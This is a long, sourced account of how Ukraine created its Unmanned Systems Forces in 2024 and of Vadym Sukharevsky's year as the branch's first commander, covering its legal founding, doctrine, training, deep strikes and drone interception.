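# Vadym Sukharevsky and the founding of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

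## How the branch was created and why Sukharevsky was chosen to lead it

The Unmanned Systems Forces are the branch of Ukraine's armed forces that specialises in drones, which fly, sail or drive with no crew on board. Ukraine created the branch in 2024, in the third year of Russia's full-scale invasion, and Ukrainian officials present it as the first of its kind in the world. Its first commander, Colonel Vadym Sukharevsky (also spelled Sukharevskyi), served from June 2024 until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him a year later.

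Ukrainian forces have flown drones since the war with Russia began in the eastern region of Donbas in 2014, at first to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire, according to OSW (2025), a Polish state research centre. They had few drones early on. Soldiers usually had to buy them with their own money, and military decision-makers were slow to see their potential, Kateryna Bondar writes in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The full-scale invasion of February 2022 changed that. By the spring of 2024, Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi in *A Conversation with Ukraine's Deputy Commander-in-Chief* that the army no longer fired a single shot without a drone. He was surely exaggerating, but the army did already have drones nearly everywhere.

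### Drones and jamming

Bondar described the main types of drone at a public CSIS briefing, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). The oldest is the small camera quadcopter, typically a Chinese-made DJI Mavic costing about $2,000, used for reconnaissance. The FPV ("first-person view") drone is cheaper, at $200 to $1,000. Its pilot wears goggles that show its camera's view and usually flies it into a target five to fifteen kilometres away. Larger multi-rotor drones, which began as crop sprayers, drop bombs and return. Long-range drones resemble small aeroplanes and make deep strikes on refineries, air bases and other targets far behind the front.

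Sea drones began as speedboats packed with explosives, which operators steered through the Starlink satellite network. Ground robots came later, mostly from 2023. Bondar rated them most useful for hauling supplies and evacuating the wounded, and least useful as gun platforms, because a robot moving over rough ground cannot shoot accurately.

Most of these machines need a radio link to their pilot. Sukharevsky explained in Ukrinform's *Vadym Sukharevsky, Commander, Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) that Russian jamming mainly targets this link, which forces Ukraine to keep changing its equipment. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, but it has to carry the cable, and the added weight means it can carry less explosive. Samuel Bendett, who spoke alongside Bondar, said that developing and testing a new system now takes weeks or at most several months, when it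 used to take years. A unit that hears late about the latest fix may therefore be flying drones that no longer work.

### Why a separate branch

One reason for Ukraine to rely on drones was Russia's advantage in artillery. In 2022 Russian guns fired 40,000 to 60,000 shells a day while Ukraine could fire only 5,000 to 7,000, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025). Sukharevsky called the planned branch an asymmetrical response to that superiority. His reasons had changed little by September 2025, when he had already lost the command. Sukharevskyi (2025) wrote in *Frontline Technology Innovation* that Ukraine needed fast innovation, common doctrine, trained operators and direct contact with engineers and manufacturers to beat a stronger enemy.

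The better argument for a separate branch, rather than just more drones for every brigade (a formation of a few thousand soldiers), is that Ukraine's drone effort was uneven. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, described the problem in Long War Journal's *Ukraine's new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape* (2024). Drone units got part of their equipment through crowdfunding, so a unit with a famous commander and a large social media following could be much better supplied than its neighbour. Many units were short of people. New tactics came from the bottom up, which encouraged invention but spread it unevenly. The military intelligence directorate and the internal security service carried out most of the deep strikes and attacks at sea. The civilian Ministry of Digital Transformation had been buying drones and training operators since July 2022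 under a programme called the Army of Drones.

Sukharevsky made the same point using the videos of FPV strikes on social media. Each shows what one skilled crew can do, he told Kabachynskyi, but the front is 1,000 kilometres long. He told Ukrinform that a brigade in combat lost an average of six reconnaissance quadcopters a day, and that more than a hundred brigades were fighting. That comes to over 600 quadcopters a day, not counting FPV drones.

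Zelensky's list of tasks for the branch fits this diagnosis. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Create Unmanned Systems Forces* (February 2024), he wanted special units, dedicated posts for people who work with drones, effective training, a systematic record of experience, growing production, and a way to draw in the best specialists. Most of these are administrative tasks that depend more on an office with authority over the whole army than on new machines.

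Hardie doubted how much the branch could achieve. He argued that FPV drones could at best partly replace artillery and anti-tank missiles, and that they worked better in defence than in attack. He also thought they would not solve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, though OSW found that Ukrainian leaders saw them as a possible solution. This disagreement is about what drones can do, so Hardie's doubts do little to weaken the case for spreading good practice more evenly.

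### From decree to law

The legal work took just over seven months, and sources differ on which step counts as the founding.

The process of creating the branch began on 6 February 2024, when Zelenskyy signed Decree 51/2024. According to the English text printed by RBC-Ukraine, the decree ordered the Cabinet of Ministers to study the creation of the branch with the General Staff, then send proposals to the National Security and Defence Council, which coordinates security policy under the president. *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch* (Zelenskyy, 2024) also presents the decree as a first step. When Zelenskyy named a new commander-in-chief that same month, the presidential website still listed the branch as being created, with its first commander not yet appointed.

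Later accounts often missed this distinction. For example, Centre UA, a Ukrainian civic group that reviews decrees and bills, correctly described the decree as an order to investigate an option in *Presidential decree #51/2024 of February 6, 2024*. In its later *Draft bill #11507 of August 21, 2024*, it described the same decree as "establishing" the branch.

The group also objected to the procedure, arguing that the president had no constitutional authority to give the Cabinet such an order and that he could have consulted the General Staff and sent parliament a bill himself. The constitutional claim is one organisation's legal opinion, but the practical complaint looks sound because the eventual bill contained little and took a long time to arrive.

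On 7 May the Cabinet backed a draft presidential decree on the branch, which the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had written. Defence Minister Rustem Umierov announced that his ministry would prepare a law. A background note in Ukrinform's *Zelensky approves NSDC decision to create Unmanned Systems Forces* says the branch was created on 7 May, but the Cabinet had only approved a draft decree that day.

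Umierov appointed Sukharevsky commander by ministerial order on 10 June, as the General Staff announced and Mind.ua's *Vadym Sukharevskyi is appointed Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces* reported. The next day officials presented the branch in Kyiv. It had an emblem, a recruiting website and, by Sukharevsky's count, more than 3,000 people. Its budget was not yet settled, and he could say only that the draft law would go to parliament soon. Savage's *Ukraine conflict*, written for the defence publisher Janes, dates the branch's official establishment to this presentation on 11 June. The state has since chosen the same date for the annual Day of the Unmanned Systems Forces, first held on 11 June 2026, according to President of Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine's Security* (2026).

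On 25 June 2024, two weeks after the presentation, the National Security and Defence Council supported the Cabinet's proposal and gave the Cabinet one month to submit the necessary proposals to parliament. Zelensky put this decision into force with Decree 382/2024. Centre UA's *Presidential decree #382/2024 of June 25, 2024* and Ukrainian News' *Zelenskyy implements NSDC decision on creation of Unmanned Systems Forces* both date the decree to 25 June, while Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces have become a separate branch of the Armed Forces* dates it to 28 June. The later date cannot be right, because Protz (2024), in *Zelenskyy approves Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council decision*, reported the decree and its number at 10:10 a.m. on 26 June.

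The Cabinet missed its deadline by almost four weeks. It approved a bill on 20 August, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian parliament supports integration of Unmanned Systems Forces into Armed Forces* (2024). Parliament registered the bill as number 11507 the next day, Ukrainian News reported in *Cabinet suggests Rada legalize creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces*.

Parliament was quicker, taking both votes in a single sitting on 3 September, with 291 deputies in favour at first reading and 294 for the bill as a whole. The official transcript, Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма пленарного засідання* (2024), is the best evidence of what the law did. In it, Deputy Defence Minister Nataliia Kalmykova explained that the bill amended Article 3 of the law on the armed forces to define the new branch's place and legal status. She added that the branch would stay within the existing size of the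 armed forces and the Defence Ministry's existing budget.

Several deputies supported the bill and complained about it in the same breath. Solomiia Bobrovska pointed out that the text came to a few words, which officials had been carrying around the corridors of neighbouring buildings for six or seven months. Vadym Ivchenko asked whether it made sense, in the middle of a war, to take five months to appoint a commander and three more to send parliament a bill. (By the calendar it was four months and then ten weeks, which hardly weakens his point.)

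Iryna Friz, who had led the working group on legislation for the Special Operations Forces, raised the most substantial objection. She called bill 11507 only a first step and said the law still had to give the new branch its own budget line, the right to manage its own funds, and social guarantees for its people. She also asked her colleagues to stop using the names of heroes such as Sukharevsky instead of giving the branch legal powers.

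Zelensky signed the law on 16 September, when parliament's website recorded its return with his signature, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy signs law on inclusion of unmanned systems Forces in separate branches*. The law placed the Unmanned Systems Forces in the same group as the Special Operations Forces, the Territorial Defence Forces and the Medical Forces. English reports call all of these "branches", but Ukrainian law reserves a separate category for the Ground Forces, the Air Force and the Navy. Sukharevsky, who compared the new branch's creation to the founding of the Air Force, and Bondar, who called it technically a peer of the other branches, both gave it a rank that the law did not.

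The branch began operating in June 2024, with a commander and staff. By the end of August, before parliament had voted, Sukharevsky was telling Ukrinform that more than a dozen of its units were already fighting. It became a separate branch in law in September.

### Why Sukharevsky

On 10 February, four months before Sukharevsky was appointed to lead the branch, Zelensky made him a deputy to the new commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, with responsibility for unmanned systems. Zelensky's address that day, published on the website of the President of Ukraine, is the closest thing to an official explanation of the choice. He said he was promoting combat commanders of the current war whom the army knew well. He added that there were more than enough theories about new technology and that the army needed practice.

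Soldiers had known Sukharevsky's name since April 2014, when, according to Good Morning America, he gave the first order to open fire on Russian militants in the Donetsk region. His interviewer at Ukrinform noted that he had acted against orders. He received the title Hero of Ukraine in 2022.

His experience with drones went back nearly as far. He told Ukrinform that in the spring of 2014 he was telling his men they could hit a great deal with a drone. He worked with drones later, as a battalion commander, a post he held from 2016 to 2021 according to NCMBC's short biography, *Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi*. He recalled that his battalion never fired a round without a drone to correct the aim. In 2017, near Mariupol, his soldiers and a volunteer unit began dropping grenades from drones. He joked at the time that this was a weapon of terrorism and would never be a weapon of victory, but it worked.

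From 2022 until his promotion, Sukharevsky led the 59th Motorized Infantry Brigade, which used drones on a large scale. He told Ukrinform that the brigade went through 50 to 60 FPV drones on an average day. He also told Kabachynskyi that in 2022 he had sent an explosive ground robot against the Russians with great success. If so, he did this before most of Ukraine's work on ground robots, by Bondar's dating. Nearly all of this rests on his own word. Savage reported that the Defence Ministry called him one of the first Ukrainian commanders to use drones effectively in combat, but the ministry had just appointed him and was not a neutral judge. Sukharevsky credited his subordinates and said his own part was to point them in the right direction and not get in the way.

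It is less clear whether the branch was also his idea. A later OSW commentary credits him with initiating it in the summer of 2024, but Zelensky had ordered the study in February, four days before he brought Sukharevsky to the high command. Sukharevsky's role in preparing the branch is clearer. During the spring, while the Cabinet was still working on its draft, he was the deputy commander-in-chief responsible for drones, and he was already telling Kabachynskyi how the new command would collect the best methods from individual units and spread them across the army.

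## What Sukharevsky planned: structure, training, doctrine and three kinds of drone

Sukharevsky explained his plan for the branch most fully in two interviews from 2024. He gave the first to Kabachynskyi in the spring, while still deputy commander-in-chief. The second, Ukrinform's *All future wars will be unmanned wars* (2024), appeared on 31 August, almost three months into his command. Neither interviewer pressed him hard, so the interviews are better evidence of what he intended than of what he had built.

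### Why he wanted a separate command

Sukharevsky began with the uneven skill of drone crews along the 1,000-kilometre front. He wanted the new command to turn the best methods for air, sea and land drones into common tactics for the whole army.

He did not expect the army to do this unprompted. He told Ukrinform that a friend, a civilian who had joined up for the war, thought armies use what they have always had well but are very conservative about anything new. Sukharevsky added that a new weapon needs a new generation of users, with tactics and procedures to match. At the branch's presentation in June, he repeated the old saying that generals always prepare for the previous war, according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘We set a precedent.’ Ukraine officially presents Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024).

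In *Ukrainian military creates new Unmanned Systems Forces branch for drone warfare* (Kushnir, 2024), Oleksandr Yarmak, a drone platoon commander, says that nothing in the new structure needed changing, so its people could create new approaches. The branch had no old habits, but it still answered to the commander-in-chief and took some of its first officers from the General Staff.

Sukharevsky liked to compare the branch with the first air forces, and he told Ukrinform that researchers would study its creation for decades. The comparison fits the branch's novelty better than its design, because an air force normally owns most of its country's combat aircraft and decides where they fly, while Sukharevsky meant to leave most drones with the brigades already using them.

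He also predicted that unmanned systems would fight all future wars. He argued that a machine is worth far less than a soldier's life, so every state that has watched this war will try to keep its soldiers away from the fighting. The incentive is real, but his own example of Krynky shows the limits of the forecast. Ukrainian soldiers held a bridgehead there across the Dnipro river, and bomber drones flew in supplies that kept them alive in a place where Ukraine still needed infantry. Maria Berlinska, a veteran who runs a centre for aerial reconnaissance, described a more modest aim. In Hromadske Radio's *The task of the new forces is to replace the infantryman* (2024), she said she wanted the branch to replace infantrymen as far as possible and pull people back from the front line.

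### The command and its units

In an early speech Sukharevsky said the branch's future units would be both a "powerful fist" and a "reliable support arm" for the combat brigades, according to UNN's *Sukharevsky*. The first role requires the branch to have its own troops, while the second mostly requires instructors, planners and people who understand supply.

Most of the tasks he listed at the June presentation involved supporting other units. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Launches Unmanned Systems Force as New Military Branch* (2024) reported that the branch would supply units with drones, recruit and train specialists, gather experience and plan operations. The drone companies would stay in the brigades. The army had formed the core platoons of these companies in late 2023, before Zelensky ordered work on a new branch. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that by the spring the army was filling the companies'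 remaining posts and adding platoons and companies for ground robots.

The branch would also have its own air, land and sea combat units, including specialised naval and deep-strike units. Sukharevsky wanted them fully combat-capable by the end of 2024. Long War Journal reported that he planned to fill 80 percent of the posts with new recruits and hand-pick the rest from existing units, to avoid depleting the brigades. Hardie suspected that this would be harder than it sounded, because good commanders and pilots were already scarce. Few people would have had to transfer to such a small branch, but the army would have missed those Sukharevsky most wanted.

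### Pilots before drones

Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that training should perhaps come before everything else. Among the things the army had to provide, he put pilots first, then drones, then ammunition for the drones. He conceded that Russia probably had more reconnaissance and FPV drones, but thought the skill of Ukrainian pilots made up for some of the difference.

A practical argument for his order of priorities is that a single FPV pilot, by his account, uses dozens of drones a day, so a bad pilot can waste dozens a day. The job also involves more than flying. Sukharevsky described operators who went for weeks without proper sleep, re-soldering circuit boards and cables and wiring up triggers of unknown quality while holding a two-kilogram munition. He called the operator a highly specialised professional. He also thought the work suited volunteers with bad backs or knees, which widened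 the pool of recruits.

Sukharevsky said the army had previously had no institutional training in unmanned systems for officers, especially those in command posts. The branch was writing courses on Ukrainian and foreign drones. It also planned to work with the private schools that already taught many pilots, to make their training more consistent.

The most distinctive part of the programme was what he called a robotic training ground, which was running by August. Military units trained there as teams in war games. Officers, sergeants and soldiers worked at a command post with a shared picture of the battlefield that combined information from all their systems. The teams carried out air strikes and aerial reconnaissance while also operating ground robots, all under heavy jamming. They tried different means of communication to keep the initiative when the enemy attacked their radio links.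 The exercises also tested the software, communications equipment and machines.

This was a sensible way to train for a war of constant jamming. Although pilots can learn to fly without jamming, a command post can only learn to handle the loss of several links at once by experiencing it. Sukharevsky did not say how many units had trained there or whether they fought better afterwards.

### Written doctrine

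By November 2024 the branch had developed a doctrine and a statute for using unmanned systems at every level from squads to battalions, Bondar wrote in CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*. A doctrine sets out principles, while a military statute is closer to a binding manual. Together they were supposed to give the whole army standard tactics, which training courses need.

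Some of the content came from people like Oleksandr Yabchanka, who led the ground-robot unit of the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion. Bondar wrote that Yabchanka passed on his experience by helping the branch write guidelines and by teaching other brigades that asked him. Written guidelines are more useful for brigades that do not ask for help, since those that do can learn without any central command.

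Ukraine's defence forces had a doctrine on unmanned systems before the branch was founded. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a Ukrainian-language guide to the laws of war, cites one dated 1 January 2024, five weeks before Zelensky's first decree on the branch. The document that Bondar credited to the branch may have been new or developed from the older one.

Bondar noted that updates to drones and their software sometimes appear within a day or two, and no such manual can keep up. It can still settle matters that change more slowly and don't depend on the model of drone, such as who confirms a target and who may call off an attack. One example is the Geneva Call guide, which two of the branch's lawyers co-wrote after Sukharevsky had left. Under its checklist, commanders should confirm a target through two independent sources where possible, and the operator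 makes the final decision to attack.

### Air, ground and sea

Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that the branch would be responsible for every type of unmanned system, from FPV drones to the long-range aircraft that hit Russian refineries, as well as sea drones and ground robots. He said they were all meant to save soldiers' lives, and that robots should fight or deal with mines whenever they could.

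Sukharevsky's task in the air, set by the president, was to counter missiles, artillery, heavy aerial bombs and enemy drones. Another priority was a Ukrainian equivalent of the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Sukharevsky did not say which units would take on each task, or by when.

His actual priorities in the air may have been narrower. Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025) cites a source in the leadership of the defence forces who said the branch chose early on to concentrate on targets 60 to 100 kilometres away and on deep strikes. The source said the branch was not interested in the first 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the front, where FPV drones mostly operate. The source was anonymous and was explaining why a rival project had gone to the Ground Forces, so the claim should be treated cautiously. But Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that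 the drone that had impressed him most was a long-range one, and he listed coordinated long-range strikes near the top of his first results. He also reported that his units were fighting where combat was heaviest along the front, so he had not abandoned shorter ranges altogether.

His plans for ground robots were less detailed. He wanted the army to have platoons and companies of them, and he wanted them to take over dangerous work, including work with mines. Individual units were already doing much of the inventing. Bondar described how the Da Vinci Wolves needed a remotely operated gun turret that could advance under fire without risking their men. The turret's manufacturer and the maker of a wheeled platform built one together, and a later version used a Steam Deck, a handheld games console, as the controller.

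Sukharevsky had more ambitious ideas for sea drones. He wanted them to launch torpedoes and carry shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and he called clearing mines from the Black Sea a critical task. He thought there might be hundreds of thousands of mines in it, but gave no basis for that number. The branch's claim to responsibility for all sea drones would be hard to exercise because other organisations were already well established at sea. Military intelligence had its own sea-drone unit, Group 13, which carried out many of the successful attacks and did not belong to the navy, according to Hooker and Parfonov's *Order of Battle of the Ukrainian Armed Forces*. Hardie wrote in June 2024 that it was still unclear how the branch would coordinate with the intelligence and security services, and Sukharevsky did not clear this up in either interview.

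### Working with manufacturers

The branch was also meant to connect drone makers with drone operators. At the June presentation, Sukharevsky said it was in contact with 90 percent of Ukrainian manufacturers and that the state was buying from more than 125 of them. According to Bondar, the branch was supposed to introduce new systems, tell the developers how they performed and train soldiers to use them.

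Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that manufacturers already had direct contact with soldiers. He described making sure they understood where development should go as a big challenge for the command. Otherwise a company might spend money on a product that the front no longer needed by the time it was ready. A headquarters that hears from many brigades is better placed to give that advice than any one brigade.

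Sukharevsky opposed reducing the market to a few standard models. Ukraine had no single platform for each type of drone, and he saw this as protection because no single Russian strike could stop production. Hardie thought the branch might do more good by favouring the successful designs, since not all the products worked well. Sukharevsky's argument is strong for having many factories but weaker for having many models, because several factories can make the same drone. Variety also makes training and repairs harder. In June he said the state was working to scale up the best models, so he accepted some selection.

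In August, Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that a total of more than 170 unmanned systems had been authorised for combat and had reached the front. Bondar later credited the branch with bringing that many into frontline use. Sukharevsky did not say that the branch had introduced them, and it cannot have introduced most of them, because it was less than three months old when he gave the figure.

### Decentralisation under a central command

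While he was building a central command, Sukharevsky called decentralisation in technology, command and communication Ukraine's key strength. He told Kabachynskyi that Russia relied on orders from the top, while Ukrainians respected hierarchy but drew their strength from horizontal connections.

He reconciled the two by centralising knowledge and leaving most units where they were. The branch would write the doctrine, organise the training and advise industry, while brigades would keep their own drone crews and go on inventing things. At the June presentation he said that taking units away from frontline brigades would be "destructive". He told reporters that existing drone units would not come under his command, because moving them would disrupt a working system and create chaos. This fits his claim that he did not much mind if subordinates reached the goal by a different route from the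 one he had ordered.

*Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (Stepanenko, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, described a different approach in Russia. The defence ministry was breaking up informal drone teams because it wanted control over the operators and more men for infantry assaults. Stepanenko expected this to slow Russian units down, because drone operators who serve inside an assault unit can respond to it quickly, while a separate drone command first has to coordinate with the infantry and artillery.

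Central purchasing carried a similar risk, because units might no longer be able to ask for the drones that suited their part of the front. Stepanenko cited a training and production centre that the Russian ministry had set up in occupied Donetsk. Russian soldiers complained that its drones worked on only one frequency, which made them easy to jam, and that nearly a third fell to the ground after launch.

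Her analysis was a forecast, and much of her evidence came from Russian military bloggers, many of whom had quarrels with the ministry. She also accepted that Russia might solve these problems in the long run. Still, some Ukrainian evidence points to the same danger. When the army turned K-2, the drone unit of the 54th Brigade, into a separate regiment, the brigade's infantry found it much harder to hold their positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Sukharevsky was right that removing a good drone unit hurts the brigade that loses it.

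People working on the Ground Forces' drone project told Ukrainska Pravda that Russian troops broke through where the line was held by weaker units, whose commanders were in no hurry to learn the new way to fight. Sukharevsky could offer such commanders manuals, courses and support, but he did not command their drone crews. His design was therefore safest for brigades that were already good and least certain to help the weak ones, even though uneven performance was his main reason for wanting a separate branch.

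### What the branch commanded in 2024

In August 2024, Sukharevsky said that more than a dozen of the branch's units were already fighting. Bondar wrote that November that the branch generally had no battalions of its own, apart from small groups with experience of particular operations. Records of individual units show that Bondar's description was wrong, or at least out of date.

The 14th Regiment joined the branch on 22 July 2024. The army had formally recognised this long-standing drone unit, which had several battalions, in August 2023, according to MilitaryLand's *14th Regiment of Unmanned Aviation Systems*. The 413th Battalion joined the branch in August 2024. Yevhen Karas, a former deputy commander of the 14th, built it from a group he already led, and it first fought in Russia's Kursk region, according to MilitaryLand's *413th Unmanned Systems Regiment*. A third unit, the 412th "Nemesis"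 Battalion, had grown to the size of a regiment by 26 December, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Nemesis drone battalion expands into regiment*.

Sukharevsky did not say what he meant by a unit, but his "more than a dozen" is compatible with these records if he was counting companies or detachments as well as battalions. Bondar was closer to the truth about proportions. The branch started in June with just over 3,000 people, about the size of one brigade, when Ukraine had more than a hundred brigades in combat. It also lacked some of the strongest drone units. Protz (2025) reported in *Two top Ukrainian drone units complete transfer from Ground Forces* that two of the best known, K-2 and the Magyar's Birds brigade, finished moving to the branch only in September 2025. Sukharevsky had been out of the job for three months by then.

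## The first year by his own account: results, shortages and bureaucracy

Most of the numbers about Sukharevsky's year in command come from interviews he gave in early 2025 to Radio Liberty, LIGA.net, Reuters and RBC-Ukraine. He was a serving officer describing his own work in wartime, and outsiders could check little of what he said. Some of his figures also cover the whole army, or units that were fighting before the branch existed.

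In August 2024 Sukharevsky said that more than 170 drone products were authorised, but this figure does not measure how well they worked. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) reported that the branch's own units were flying more than 250 models by October 2025. It treated the variety as a drawback because the models differed so much in quality and operating procedures.

### Strikes inside Russia

Sukharevsky told Radio Liberty that his units had carried out more than 220 deep strikes in 2024 and launched over 3,500 drones, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces conduct over 220 deep strikes inside Russia*. That is about 16 drones per strike. dev.ua's *Drones are not just weapons. They are the new currency of security*, an account of his RBC-Ukraine interview that spring, gives the same totals for the branch's first nine months. The totals can hardly be right for both periods,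 because Ukrainska Pravda reporters watched one of the branch's units launch about a dozen more long-range drones in February (*They set targets deep inside Russia on fire*, 2025). The later totals were probably the old ones repeated.

He said more about method. In dev.ua's *We are starting to shoot down the "Shaheeds" with FPV drones*, a report of the LIGA.net interview, he said planning and mathematics come first and hundreds of people work on the result. The planners consider Russian jamming, air defences and passive protection such as buried fuel tanks, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian military begin shooting down shaheds with FPV drones*.

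The 14th Regiment is the branch's main deep-strike unit. Its principal drone, the Liutyi, is about the size of a car and carries 165 pounds (75 kilograms) of explosives. The Washington Post's *These drones are hitting Russia’s energy sector. Moscow wants them stopped* (2025) describes the launch procedure journalists saw when they visited the regiment. A pilot in a car with a laptop follows the drone down the runway, steering it until it is fast enough to take off. An autopilot then flies it for six to eight hours along a route the crew prepared over the preceding days.

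Most of these drones miss their targets. The regiment's press officer told The Washington Post that as few as 30 percent hit. In Reuters' *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit conducting deep strikes on Russia* (2025), a battalion commander with the call sign Casper put their "efficiency" at 40 to 50 percent, a figure Reuters could not verify. At $200,000 per drone and a 30 percent hit rate, Ukraine spends roughly $670,000 per hit. That may still be cheap if the target is an ammunition depot. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, called the strikes cost-effective and good for morale, but said the damage had not changed the dynamic of the war.

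The branch's share of this campaign is also hard to determine. One of the regiment's founders, who uses the call sign Fidel, estimated that the regiment was involved in 30 to 40 percent of Ukraine's deep strikes. He was describing joint operations by several services, so his estimate includes strikes that the regiment did not carry out alone. The Security Service of Ukraine says in *SSU is one of the leaders among Defense Forces in long-range strikes* that it has hit over 200 targets deep inside Russia since the full-scale invasion began. Military intelligence and the Special Operations Forces also launch such strikes.

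The regiment owed little of its ability to the new command. It grew out of a group of special forces soldiers who found foreign attack drones in a warehouse in 2022, where people told them the drones did not fly. The soldiers trained abroad, flew the drones successfully and persuaded the then commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, to give them a battalion that September. Fidel told Ukrainska Pravda that the regiment was already "fairly autonomous" when it came under the branch in 2024. Sukharevsky could reasonably count its strikes among his units' results, but they are weak evidence of what a separate branch had added.

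He admitted that Ukraine could not scale up its effective strikes under current conditions. In Interfax-Ukraine's *One hundred percent of drones, flying on Russian territory, of Ukrainian production* (2025), he said that if the United States restricted its aid, his only concerns would be money and the technology that money supports. He also said that every drone flying into Russia was Ukrainian-made. This seems to conflict with Casper's estimate that 10 percent or more of the regiment's drones came from abroad, unless the regiment used the foreign ones for other work.

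Later evidence supports what he said about money, although the regiment's supply did improve. Casper said in March 2025 that it was not yet fully supplied, but by December its commander was reporting in Euromaidan Press' *95% made in Ukraine* (2025) that it had no shortages for its current tasks. By the following spring, Ukraine was launching about as many deep strikes as Russia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drones every day* (2026). But Robert Brovdi, Sukharevsky's successor, said in AP's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) that he could strike seven times as many military targets in Crimea if Western allies paid their pledges faster.

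### New weapons at shorter range

Sukharevsky described the defence against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, as a series of moves and countermoves. Ukraine first formed thousands of mobile fire groups to shoot them down. Russia responded by changing the drones' altitude, and Ukraine was starting to hit them with FPV drones. He told LIGA.net that this was already producing real results, but gave no figures.

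The use of drones to intercept Shaheds did grow. Kobernyk reports in *Ukraine produces a lot of drones, but there are still not enough* that Arsen Zhumadilov, head of the state's Defence Procurement Agency, said in July 2025 that the agency had ordered tens of thousands of interceptor drones. UNITED24 Media's *From Garage Workshops to Deep Strikes* credits the branch with intercepting more than 7,600 Shaheds and decoys in its "first year", though it is unclear which twelve months that covers.

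Ukrainian crews were also hunting Russian reconnaissance drones. Sukharevsky recalled that in 2022 seven Orlan drones, spotting for artillery, could stop Ukrainian movement for up to 11 hours. By early 2025, he said, there were dozens of times fewer Russian reconnaissance flights. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s FPV “air defenses” slash Russian drone reconnaissance capabilities* linked the wide use of FPV interceptors to the branch's founding, but gave no evidence that brigades would not have adopted them anyway.

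Most of his other examples were about range. One FPV drone had hit a tank more than 34 kilometres away, well beyond the usual five to fifteen, and a bomber drone had hit a Buk-M3 air defence system at 57 kilometres. In Reuters' *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (2025), published on 5 March, he described a mothership drone his units were already using. It carries two FPV drones up to 70 kilometres, releases them and relays their radio signals so that the pilot can still control them.

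In the same interview, Sukharevsky discussed a laser that had shot down fixed-wing drones in tests. He wanted to use it in combat but gave no date. He also estimated that thousands of ground robots were working along the entire front, so fewer soldiers had to go to dangerous places to fight or carry supplies. In February, he had told Radio Liberty that the branch was still developing tactics for these robots.

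The branch was further behind at sea. Sukharevsky told Radio Liberty that it had begun refining its operations there and that he believed it would soon move to the practical phase. His remark to RBC-Ukraine that a country without a navy had shown it could destroy one therefore referred mostly to the work of other Ukrainian services.

### Why he thought NATO was unprepared

Sukharevsky told Reuters that, from what he saw and heard, no NATO army was ready to resist a "cascade of drones". He said the reason was elementary mathematics. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the simplest decoys cost several thousand. An air defence missile usually costs hundreds of thousands or millions, and the defender also has to pay for the ship, aircraft or ground system that fires it.

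This comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A million-dollar missile is worth firing if it saves a power station. Limited supply is a better argument. Many countries keep few interceptor missiles, and Russia often sends more than a hundred drones at once, so even a rich army that fires a missile at each one will run out.

He had made a similar point to Ukrinform in August 2024, comparing Ukraine with Israel. He said Israel had repelled one Shahed attack with the help of what he called dozens of countries, while Ukraine faced such attacks every day without an alliance fighting beside it.

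Ukraine's experience suggests that armies can fix the problem. The country used machine guns on pickup trucks and military aircraft to save missiles, and dev.ua carried a report that the branch had downed a Shahed worth over $150,000 with a $5,000 product, a price difference that favours the defender. Sukharevsky gave a general impression of NATO rather than an assessment of each army, but his arithmetic explains why expensive missiles alone would not be enough.

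### Automated targeting and the decision to strike

Automated targeting protects a drone from jamming in the last part of its flight, when it no longer needs a radio link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and selects a target through its camera, then artificial intelligence software tracks the target's image and steers the drone into it. According to OSW, the drone covers a few hundred metres on its own. Jamming can still defeat it earlier, while the pilot is looking for a target.

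Sukharevsky believed that at least half of Ukraine's frontline drone units were using such systems to some degree, and he expected most drones in combat to have them eventually. Seven months later, OSW found that poor camera video often prevented the software from identifying a target, and that the software could not reliably aim at a weak spot on a tank. It concluded that the technology needed more work before wide deployment. The two accounts are compatible because Sukharevsky's half includes units that have only a few of these drones.

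Sukharevsky's rule was that a human, not AI, must decide to strike. The army gives up nothing by following this rule with the systems he was describing, because the pilot makes that decision by selecting the target. The rule does not guarantee that anyone can call off the attack afterwards, since the drone is designed to continue without its link to the pilot.

The rule would matter more for drones that find their own targets. By October 2025 Ukraine had begun initial tests of drones that could detect and attack vehicles by themselves, and OSW thought drones would eventually be given the decision to strike. Sukharevsky told RBC-Ukraine he predicted that in the next major war one swarm of drones would fight another while people only observed and adjusted. A person probably could not approve each strike in such a battle. Perhaps he meant the rule for attacks on people and the forecast for machines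 destroying machines, but he did not say so.

The other answer to jamming was to control drones by fibre-optic cable, which Ukraine lost time in adopting. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi in spring 2024 that Ukraine was already using such drones, and called them promising and cost-effective. According to OSW, the Ukrainian military had tried the idea in 2023 and dropped it in favour of AI guidance. Russia used fibre-optic drones on a large scale from early 2025, which helped it push Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region.

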